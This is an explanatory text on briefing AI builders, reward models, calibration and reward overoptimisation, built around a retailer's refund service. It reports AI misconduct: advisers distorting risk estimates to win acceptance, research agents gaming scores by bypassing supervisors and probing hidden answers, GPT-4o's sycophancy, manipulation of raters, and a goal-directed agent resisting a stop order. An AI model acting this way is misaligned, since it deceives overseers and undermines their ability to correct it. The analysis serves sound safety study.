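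Drexler's system also stores finished designs in a shared library. This saves work, but a reused part carries decisions that someone made for a different purpose. If the warranty service rejects claims that lack a receipt and the refund builder reuses its claim checker, the refund service will require a receipt too. The head of customer service never confirmed that rule for refunds, so the builder should show her the reused parts as well as the new ones.

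A specification does not have to define everything formally. Drexler points out that developers of translation systems never write down what it means to translate a language. The training data, the scoring and the limits on resources define the task implicitly. The retailer could likewise use last year's staff decisions as examples of how to handle refunds well. But if overworked staff refused most claims without receipts in the weeks after Christmas, the service will learn to do the same. Choosing the examples is therefore part of writing the brief, and someone who knows how staff made those decisions should review the examples.

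### Asking for options, with their costs and risks

The head of customer service may not have known she had to answer the question behind the better brief's rule about receipts. The builder could have answered it for her or recommended one answer, but it would do better to set out several. One request in fifty, or 40 a day, comes without a receipt. Suppose that 36 of these are honest, 4 are false, and each is for 40 pounds.

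| Option | Honest customers refused per day | False claims paid per day | Staff time per day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 36 | None | None | Customers who are owed money leave for good |
| Pay them all | None | 160 pounds | None | Word spreads and false claims increase |
| Look up the order, and send claims with no match to staff | About 1 | 40 pounds | 2 hours | Claims pile up when staff are short |

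Drexler recommends asking for sets of options because people's preferences do not always fit on one consistent scale. The head of customer service may be unable to put a price in pounds on an unfair refusal, yet still know which row of the table she prefers. The builder does not need to know how she would trade one column against another either. It can drop any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and let her choose from the rest. None of the three options in the table would be dropped by this rule, so she would choose among all three.

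A table like this is useful only if the builder reports the figures honestly, which depends partly on how developers score its advice in training. They can score advice by its results. If the client accepts a recommendation with probability P, an accepted recommendation has value V, and a rejected one is worth nothing, the expected score is P × V. Alternatively, developers can score advice by its value if accepted, which is V.

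Suppose option A, looking up orders, has a value of 10, and option B, paying every claim, has a value of 6. The head of customer service would accept A 40% of the time, because it takes up staff time, and B 90% of the time.

| | Value if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Score by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Option B | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |

A builder scored by results recommends B. This is reasonable in itself, since a good recommendation is useless if nobody follows it. But the builder can also raise its score by misleading the client, without improving either option. If it leaves out the risk that false claims will increase, and she then always accepts B, B's score rises from 5.4 to 6.0. If it plays down the staff time that A needs and raises her chance of accepting it to 70%, A scores 7.0. Drexler expects an adviser trained this way to distort its estimates of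 costs, benefits and risks.

Suppose the builder is scored on how much its recommendation would be worth if accepted. It will recommend A, which scores 10 while the alternative scores 6, regardless of how likely the person deciding is to agree. Persuading her doesn't raise its score, so it has no reason to distort the figures. It may recommend something she will almost certainly reject, but this matters less if it offers several options. The advice can still be bad if the builder has misjudged A's value, or if A meets the stated objective in a way nobody wanted, even though the builder presents it honestly.

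Drexler reasons that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is. This holds if the client's choice is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. In practice, her choice may depend on what she knows about those other factors. Suppose A is worth 10 when staff can spare two hours a day and only 2 when they cannot. The head of customer service knows which is the case and accepts A only when staff have the time, which is 40% of the time. Every accepted recommendation of A is then worth 10. But if the company imposed A everywhere because of that record, A's average value would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, which is less than B's.

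This also gives the builder a new way to manipulate people. If its score is the average value of the recommendations that clients accept, it can raise the average by scaring off clients who would benefit only a little. A manager whose best option is A, worth a gain of 2, then ends up with nothing while the builder's score goes up. Developers can reduce this problem by valuing every option in every situation, whether or not anyone accepts it. At the retailer, the builder could run all three receipt rules on the same past requests, with and without spare staff.

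Competition between AI companies may undo the benefit of careful scoring. Drexler warns that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' advice, the advice that sells best will often be harmful, much as the news that attracts most attention is often false. The retailer rents its builder, and a manager may well keep the builder whose proposals she enjoys reading. A company that trains its builder to be candid about staff time could lose her business to one that does not. The retailer can partly counter this by comparing each builder's forecasts with what happened, using figures that someone else collected, since builders sometimes overstate their results.

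### When people set the problem and agents do the research

Agents can do a great deal once people have turned a vague goal into a measurable one. In one Anthropic project, they outperformed two human researchers. The goal was to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can yet test that directly, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, substituted a small language model for the human supervisor and one about eight times larger for the more capable system. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents had to find a way to train the larger model well using only the small model's unreliable judgements.

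The project scored each method by the share it recovered of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model got 60% of cases right and the strong model got 80%, a method that reached 75% would score 0.75. The two human researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four published methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour of an agent's work. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could start from the human researchers' versions of the earlier methods and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

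People set the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight the training gave to different examples. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposing ideas to writing a plan and then the code, the agents could not try a small experiment before committing to a large one. For work like this, a brief should fix the goal, the limits and the measure, but leave the method open.

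The agents gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the strong model to pick it, which bypassed the weak supervisor. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, and concluded that people must inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results.

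The agents' legitimate methods were only partly successful elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, its score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only one. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents had worked with. The agents had largely delivered what the brief asked for, a high score on one dataset with two small models.

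For their follow-up in August 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote a fuller brief. Each agent had to correct one fault in a small model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The brief defined the fault as a specific behaviour, named the tests, gave the model's starting scores, and listed rules that a monitoring model enforced. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. Before training, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the results, so it could not invent a justification later. The researchers hid one more test for each fault from the agents.

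The best methods improved the secret test score for all ten faults and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over, which supports using several measures. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the attempt with Sonnet 4, but the agent developed its solution on the large model, so the result is not evidence that methods found on small models carry over to large ones.

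Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed people to suggest methods. They gave 30 teams of agents an idea from an experienced safety researcher to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven faults the safety researchers had worked on, though these researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

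People still chose the faults and the tests. A new or very rare fault has no test, so agents cannot measure their progress on it until someone notices it and works out how to test for it.

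## Building a model of what people approve of

The brief for the refund service does not cover a kettle that was a gift. The customer has no receipt, the order is in her aunt's name, and she would rather not tell her aunt that the kettle broke. An experienced employee would know what to do, but the service has to predict what staff and customers would think of each possible response.

An *approval model* is a learned model that predicts whether people would approve of an action or result. Researchers usually call it a reward model, because developers mostly use its scores as rewards when they train other systems. Drexler would also use it earlier in development, to suggest defaults and limits for a new service.

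### Where the evidence comes from

The most common evidence is a comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that a system could learn a lot from a small number of comparisons. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots or Atari games. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they could not compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that contractors said they could not compare. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people recognise easily but would struggle to define in a formula.

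Staff at the retailer might need a minute to compare two replies to a refund request, so 1,000 comparisons would take about 17 hours. But each comparison records only which reply the rater preferred, so the builder cannot tell whether the rater cared about the money, the reason or the tone.

A company can write principles that explain what makes an answer good, and a person or a language model then checks answers against them. An early example is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a language model judges answers against a list of principles. Developers often combine principles with other evidence. For example, OpenAI's training signals take into account whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the company's Model Spec and whether users like it.

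Drexler proposed a much larger source, the record of how people react to what others do. It includes news, history, fiction, advice columns, legal codes and court records. He quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and "other people having opinions about it". Court records are especially useful because they contain an act, the arguments on both sides and a reasoned judgement.

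Developers now routinely use much of this record, because they build approval models from language models trained on enormous collections of text. An approval model has therefore absorbed many human opinions before anyone collects a comparison. It may also have absorbed prejudices, the subject of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The record is also lopsided, because customers who feel cheated write reviews and those who were fairly refused mostly don't.

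Drexler suggests filling gaps in the record by inviting people to "fool the AI" with difficult cases they make up. Support staff could do this in an afternoon. They might invent a customer who wants to return half of a matching pair, or one whose former husband has already claimed the refund.

### Turning comparisons into scores

An approval model of the standard kind reads a request and an answer and produces one number, the score. Developers relate scores to choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

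P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 1 more than B, that chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

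Fitting the model means adjusting it until its scores agree with the raters' choices as well as possible. For each comparison, developers calculate a penalty called the loss:

loss = log[1 + exp(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer)]

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

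| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The loss is large when the model confidently predicts one choice and the rater makes the other, even if the rater is the one who is wrong. If a tired rater clicks on the wrong answer in an obvious case where the scores differ by 10, the loss is about 10, and training will distort the scores to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted chance of any choice between 5% and 95%, so the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

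Because only differences matter, adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore does not mean that people would approve. Both replies to the woman with her aunt's kettle might be bad, and the model could rank them correctly without its scores showing that they are bad. A company that wants to know the chance that people would disapprove of a single action has to show raters one action at a time and ask whether they approve. Alternatively, it can include a standard fallback, such as passing the case to staff, among the answers that raters compare. If an action scores below the fallback, people would rather the service did not take it.

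### Rubrics and models that reason

The Bradley-Terry formula is still widely used. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) call it the canonical approach and use it to train their own models. Since then, developers have put much of their effort into making the reasons for a score explicit.

One way to do this is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can check separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rubrics that score several qualities on a scale from rubrics made up of yes-or-no questions. A rubric can cover the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. This would matter if the refund service correctly refused a false claim but did so because of the customer's postcode.

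Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used yes-or-no criteria with weights. The score is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Using their weights, a rubric for a customer who has a valid claim but no receipt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Polite refusal for lack of a receipt | Blunt message passing the case to staff |
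|---|---|---|---|
| Pays what the customer is owed or passes the case to staff | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Does not refuse only because there is no receipt | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Gives a true reason | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Is polite | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

Someone who disagrees with a score can see which criterion or weight to change. But with a fixed sum, enough small strengths may outweigh a serious fault. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and having it produce one overall rating, though this makes it somewhat harder to see how each criterion affected the score.

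The researchers also tested whether rubrics help a judge agree with people. Language models of several sizes scored pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had altered. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than when it simply gave a mark out of ten, and the smallest judges improved most. The rubrics had to suit each question, because a generic list missed what mattered. A language model wrote better rubrics when it could see a good reference answer. The retailer could therefore ask experienced staff to write ideal replies to a few hundred difficult requests and have a language model turn each one into a rubric.

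Comparisons can also help train a rubric writer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that trains one partly by rewarding rubrics that rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

Many recent approval models also reason in words before they give a score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) prompts a model to write a rubric, assess each answer against it and then score each one from 0 to 10. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a written procedure for finding the resources it needed, such as a checklist or a program that tests code. This raised its average on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the resources into its instructions instead lowered the average to 81.0, so giving a retailer's judge more policy documents may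 not improve it.

A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly trained better story-writing models, as rated by a larger AI judge. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Part of the difficulty is overoptimisation, in which training raises a system's score while real approval falls.

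### How accurate the models are

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six subjects, the approval model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 models. The best one overall in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored as follows:

| Subject | Score |
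|---|---|
| Keeping to the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% |
| Questions with several right answers | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% |
| Average | 84.1% |

By June 2026, the judge in *Skill-RM* had reached 85.0%, or 86.0% with extra material about each case. The weak result on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, matters for the retailer because a refund policy is full of similar conditions, like a 30-day limit. Ordinary code can check a date perfectly, so the retailer should leave such conditions to code and use the approval model for questions of judgement.

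Judging what an agent did on a computer is a separate skill. According to *OSReward* (2026), developers commonly want about 90% accuracy before they use a judge in training, and the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%. Smaller open models scored up to twenty points lower.

The retailer needs to measure accuracy on its own requests, because these figures are not error rates for the refund service. Benchmark designers choose difficult cases, while most refund requests are easy. The retailer also needs separate figures for groups such as customers without receipts, because an average can hide the errors that matter most to the people affected. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee less social bias.

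### Approving of an event and predicting it

Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. An approval model predicts only the approval. Suppose the builder proposes that customers without a receipt can claim a refund by sending a photograph of the broken item. The model correctly predicts that people will approve of the rule, which seems considerate. Three weeks later, a photograph of a cracked kettle is circulating online, and hundreds of strangers are using it to claim refunds.

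If someone had described that outcome to the approval model, it would have predicted strong disapproval, but nobody had thought of it. Suppose 1% of people would disapprove of the rule if customers used it honestly, and 90% would if it led to a wave of false claims. If the builder forecasts a 1% chance of such a wave, the overall chance of disapproval is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 1.9%. If the real chance of a wave is 20%, it is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 19%. The approval model was right about both outcomes, so the tenfold error came entirely from the forecast.

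Approval models are therefore most useful against plans whose intended effects are bad. A builder that planned to cut complaints by hiding the complaint form would have to describe that step somewhere, and a reasonable approval model would give it a low rating. Unforeseen consequences need other safeguards, such as trials on a few customers and limits on how much a new rule can pay out.

The models can still help somewhat with side effects. Drexler notes that a model of what people approve of also contains information about what they consider significant. A builder instructed to avoid side effects could use the model to ignore a change in the order of log entries and pay attention to a change in how long pensioners wait for their money. But the builder has to foresee a change before it can use the model to assess it.

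### When to ask a person

An approval model's predictions will often be uncertain, but a person is usually available to ask. Drexler suggests consulting someone when people are likely to care about an action and the model can't reliably predict whether they would approve. He expects predictions of whether people will care to be more reliable than predictions of whether they will approve. For example, it is easy to predict that people will care if the service closes a large number of claims at once, but harder to predict whether they will think it was right.

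A simple rule makes this more exact:

Ask when (chance of disapproval) × (harm if people disapprove) > (cost of asking)

Suppose the refund service finds 125 claims for 40 pounds each that look like duplicates of claims it has already paid. If it refuses them all and they are genuine, customers lose 5,000 pounds. Asking a member of staff to check them costs 15 pounds of working time.

If the approval model gives a 2% chance of disapproval, the expected harm is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 pounds, so the service should ask. At 0.1%, the expected harm is 5 pounds, so it should proceed. The dividing line is 15 / 5,000, or 0.3%.

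Suppose the model's estimate is 0.1% but the true chance is 1%. The expected harm is 50 pounds, and the service proceeds when it should have asked. Over 1,000 decisions of this size, the company expects one bad outcome costing 5,000 pounds but gets about ten, costing 50,000 pounds. Asking every time would have cost 15,000 pounds. The model has still been right 99% of the time, so an accuracy figure would give little warning.

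The rule depends on the model's *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if people disapprove of about 2% of the actions to which it gives a 2% chance of disapproval, and likewise for every other figure. Small probabilities are expensive to check. If the true chance of disapproval were 1%, a run of 300 approved actions would still happen about 5% of the time. The retailer therefore needs about 300 checks without a single disapproval to be fairly confident that the chance is below 1%, and about 1,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.3%. At 15 pounds per check, 300 checks would cost 4,500 pounds and 1,000 would cost 15,000 pounds.

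The retailer should choose the actions for these checks at random from those where the model would have proceeded. If staff see only the cases the service asks about, they will never find the ones where it was wrongly confident. For rare decisions with large consequences, the retailer may never collect enough checks, so it is safer for the service to keep asking.

Some approval models give a range as well as a single estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares such models by whether their predictions are correct and whether they are confident in the correct ones. A cautious service would apply the rule to the worst figure in the range, so it would ask a person if the estimate were 0.1% but the range extended to 1%. This is a small version of Russell's more general proposal that machines should be uncertain about the true objective, because uncertainty makes them more willing to defer to people.

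The rule also assumes that asking prevents the harm. If staff catch only four bad actions in five, the benefit of asking falls by a fifth and the dividing line rises from 0.3% to 0.375%. The system would then consult careless reviewers less often, which would be perverse, so the company should first find out why they miss things. Someone must also put a figure on the harm, and a loss of forty pounds that means little to the retailer may be a week's food for a customer.

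Answers are worth keeping because they spread the effort of asking over many later cases. Drexler expects one person's advice to improve every copy of a service. Once a staff member has explained how to treat a gift, the service can use that answer for the next hundred gifts, provided someone has checked that they are alike.

### Flattery and polish

Raters sometimes reward an answer for the wrong reasons. Gunjal and colleagues note that approval models trained on comparisons tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, as well as the raters' biases. A confident reply with neat headings can score well even if it gets the policy wrong.

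The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this directly. As *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains, its designers put errors into some answers and gave others a more polished style, so a model does well only if it rates substance above style. In the results that *Skill-RM* collects, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 73.1% on RM-Bench as a judge, but the Skywork model scored 92.8%, so the weakness is common but not inevitable.

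The retailer can run a similar test by giving its approval model the same decision twice, once in plain words and once in flattering ones. A large change in the score means that the model is grading the wording. Language models used as judges also favour text they wrote themselves, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes. If the retailer's builder and its approval model come from the same model family, the builder's work may score higher than it deserves.

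In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, but that principle was only one of several influences in training.

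Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company's release process had no test for flattery, and it decided to release the model based on the test results and the user trial. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

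The thumbs-up data may have predicted users' reactions well. People like agreement when they receive it, and OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The user trial could not expose the fault because it measured much the same thing as the training signal. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems of this kind, even when user trials look good.

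A refund service could go wrong in the same way if customers rated it as soon as it replied. Customers who never receive any money would still give high ratings to a reply like "You are quite right, and we are looking into this urgently." The retailer should ask them to rate the service again a month later, when they know whether they got their refund.

### Cases unlike the training data

An approval model may predict poorly on requests and answers other than those it learned from. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured this by altering test questions and answers and recording how accuracy changed. On one set of safety questions, the worst alteration lowered the accuracy of a small model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, by 43 percentage points. A version more than ten times larger lost 27 points, while the Skywork model lost none under any of the ten alterations. Developers therefore cannot rely on size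 to make an approval model robust.

At the retailer, the training data might come from a year without product recalls. When a manufacturer then recalls a kettle that catches fire, thousands of customers ask for refunds long after the usual deadline. The model has learned that people approve of refusing late claims, and it may predict that they would approve of refusing these with just as much confidence.

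Comparing the model's predictions with fresh human judgements every week would reveal the drop in accuracy. Training several approval models on different samples of the data and watching for requests on which they disagree can give an earlier warning. Christiano and colleagues used such disagreement to choose which clips to show their raters, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Disagreement also gives no warning if all the models have learned the same outdated pattern, as might happen with the recall.

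### When raters disagree

Suppose 70 raters out of 100 would pay the woman with her aunt's kettle and 30 would refuse her. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this with a score difference of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The difference could be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards paying. Either decision would be acceptable if the raters were nearly indifferent, but if they are really split, 30 people may be angry. The retailer can tell these cases apart only if it keeps the individual ratings and asks raters how strongly they feel.

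AI judges do not remove the disagreement. Strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, but the figure varies with the task and the raters' expertise. A judge can also be consistent without being right. The paper cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that bore little relation to a human panel's scores.

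*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined contested cases in three sets of software tasks. One task was to rate whether a programmer's note explained the reason for a change in the code. Much of GPT-4's apparent lead over people in matching the pooled ratings came from an unfair comparison, because pooling averages out individual quirks. The lead shrank when the researchers scored a single human rater against the pooled ratings of the others. Across all three sets, the best judges from the original studies did worse overall than a human rater measured the same way, and three newer models brought no consistent improvement. The paper recommends keeping human review for contested cases.

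### Whose approval counts

Disagreement is harder to settle when it is between groups. Suppose the retailer asks people about a rule against refunds without a receipt. Twenty percent of customers who lack a receipt approve of it, compared with 70% of support staff and 95% of the finance department. The approval model's prediction depends on how many people from each group the retailer asked.

| Raters without receipts | Raters from support | Raters from finance | Overall approval |
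|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 80% |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 62% |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 43% |

Whoever recruited the raters has in effect decided the refund policy, and may have simply picked colleagues who were available. A random sample of customers would not solve this problem. Only one refund request in fifty comes without a receipt, so 98% of the sample might never be harmed by the rule and could see it as a sensible precaution against fraud. The customers it does harm would hardly affect the score.

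Drexler says that approval models for broad use must account for the diversity of human preferences, but he does not say how to weigh those preferences. He expects the task to be fairly easy for self-driving cars, where people mostly want the same things, and perhaps intractable for systems with broad effects on human affairs. ChatGPT is closer to the second case. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that, after the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit all of its 500 million users.

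A retailer has an easier job because it can divide the question into parts. The law settles what customers are entitled to, whatever the raters think. The finance department can judge what the company can afford, and customers can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them. For the remaining questions, the approval model should give a separate approval score for each group, and the service should pass a case to a person when any group strongly disapproves. Staff will have more questions to answer, and managers must decide how much disapproval from one group is enough to stop a rule that the others want.

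They also have to decide which kinds of disapproval count. Drexler observes that people approve and disapprove of one another's preferences as well as actions. Some raters will think it rude to return a present for cash, and an approval model will learn this as readily as their dislike of fraud. Unless someone at the retailer excludes such judgments, they will count against the woman returning the kettle her aunt gave her.

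## Training AI systems on human approval

In *approval-based training*, a developer trains a system to act in ways that a person, or an approval model, rates highly. In the retailer's case, the AI company that rents out the builder trains it on ratings of its work, and the builder may then train the refund service on ratings of its replies. A fault from the builder's training spreads further than one from the refund service's training. If the fault appears in 2% of the builder's projects, and customers use the builder to make 50,000 services a year, about 1,000 of those services will have it.

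### Acting on approval or pursuing an outcome

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action with the best expected outcome.

Suppose the builder's task is to reduce false refund claims, and an engineer tells it to stop. A goal-directed builder that expects fraud to rise if it stops has a reason to keep running. An approval-directed builder stops because the engineer would rate that action highest, even if the builder is right that fraud will rise. Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* presents this as one of the main advantages of the design. Another is that developers do not have to decide in advance what the agent should value. If their first ideas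 are wrong, people will disapprove of acting on them, and the agent will change course.

The essay also argues that people can judge actions more easily than outcomes. Judging a whole future might require knowledge that nobody has, but an overseer can judge an action knowing only what the agent knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, for example, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the agent's evidence, not where it actually is.

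Judging an agent's actions is still demanding when the agent knows more than the overseer. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it plays badly if she is a weak player. Christiano accepts that whichever is weaker, the overseer or the agent, limits the quality of the decisions. He proposes having AI assistants help the overseer judge, but considers it an open question whether they can tell her everything the agent knows.

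She also has to use the rating scale carefully. Suppose the builder wants to delete a table of old orders. It sees a 1% chance that the refund service still needs the table, and it assumes the engineer knows whether it does. If she gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, deletion has an expected rating of 0.99 and the builder deletes the table. If she would give a ruinous deletion −1,000, the expected rating is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, and the builder leaves the table alone. (Christiano's own example is a bridge that may collapse.)

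A more serious objection is that an agent can win approval by manipulating the people who rate it. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that an agent trained on people's ratings will tend towards actions that distort the judgement of whoever looks at them, and that some safety researchers think this rules out the approach. The builder might describe a risky change so reassuringly that the engineer approves it in seconds. Christiano replies that a goal-directed agent trained on human feedback has the same problem.

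He also expects approval-directed agents to fail gently. He thinks that if the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, and people will notice and correct it. This is plausible for an agent that considers a few ordinary actions and predicts which one the overseer would prefer. It is less plausible when a search covers millions of possibilities, as in most approval-based training, because the search will also find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake.

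### The training objective

Developers usually start with a model that already writes reasonable answers and adjust it to raise this quantity:

average approval score − w × KL divergence from the original model

The first term is the approval model's average score for the answers that the model in training writes to many requests. It pushes that model towards answers that people are predicted to like.

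The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, then averaging over the new model's answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the original rarely gave.

The weight w sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model sends half of all doubtful claims to staff and refuses the other half, and the approval model gives a score of 1 for sending a claim to staff and 0 for refusing it.

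| Share of doubtful claims sent to staff | Average score | KL divergence | Objective if w = 1 | Objective if w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

Training settles at about 73% with a penalty weight of 1 and about 98% with a weight of 0.25. The penalty is needed because the approval model learned from answers much like the original model's, and its scores become less reliable as the trained model's answers move away from those. Some researchers express the same idea as a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, maximise the average score while keeping the KL divergence at or below a fixed value.

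The penalty does not account for how much a change matters to people. If the original model opened half its replies with "Hello" and the new one always does, the divergence is 0.69. If the original refused half of the customers who had no receipt and the new one refuses them all, that adds only 0.69 / 50, or about 0.014, because such customers make one request in fifty. A company that trains a refund service or a builder therefore needs separate checks on the rare cases it cares about.

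### When a higher score means less approval

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of overoptimisation, in which real approval falls while the score keeps rising. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large approval model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller approval models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

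The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest approval score. Nobody retrains anything, but the answers that come out differ from the model's usual ones, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that true approval, as the large model judged it, followed this curve:

true approval = d(a − bd)

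Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and true approval starts from 0 for the original model. The constant a describes how much approval rises at first, and b how strongly the errors of the approval model pull it down. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
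| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

True approval peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5. With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing among 100 and takes 600 times as much compute. The approval score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

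Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and error to give answers that score well. It followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d), with its own constants, and used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same approval. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for another.

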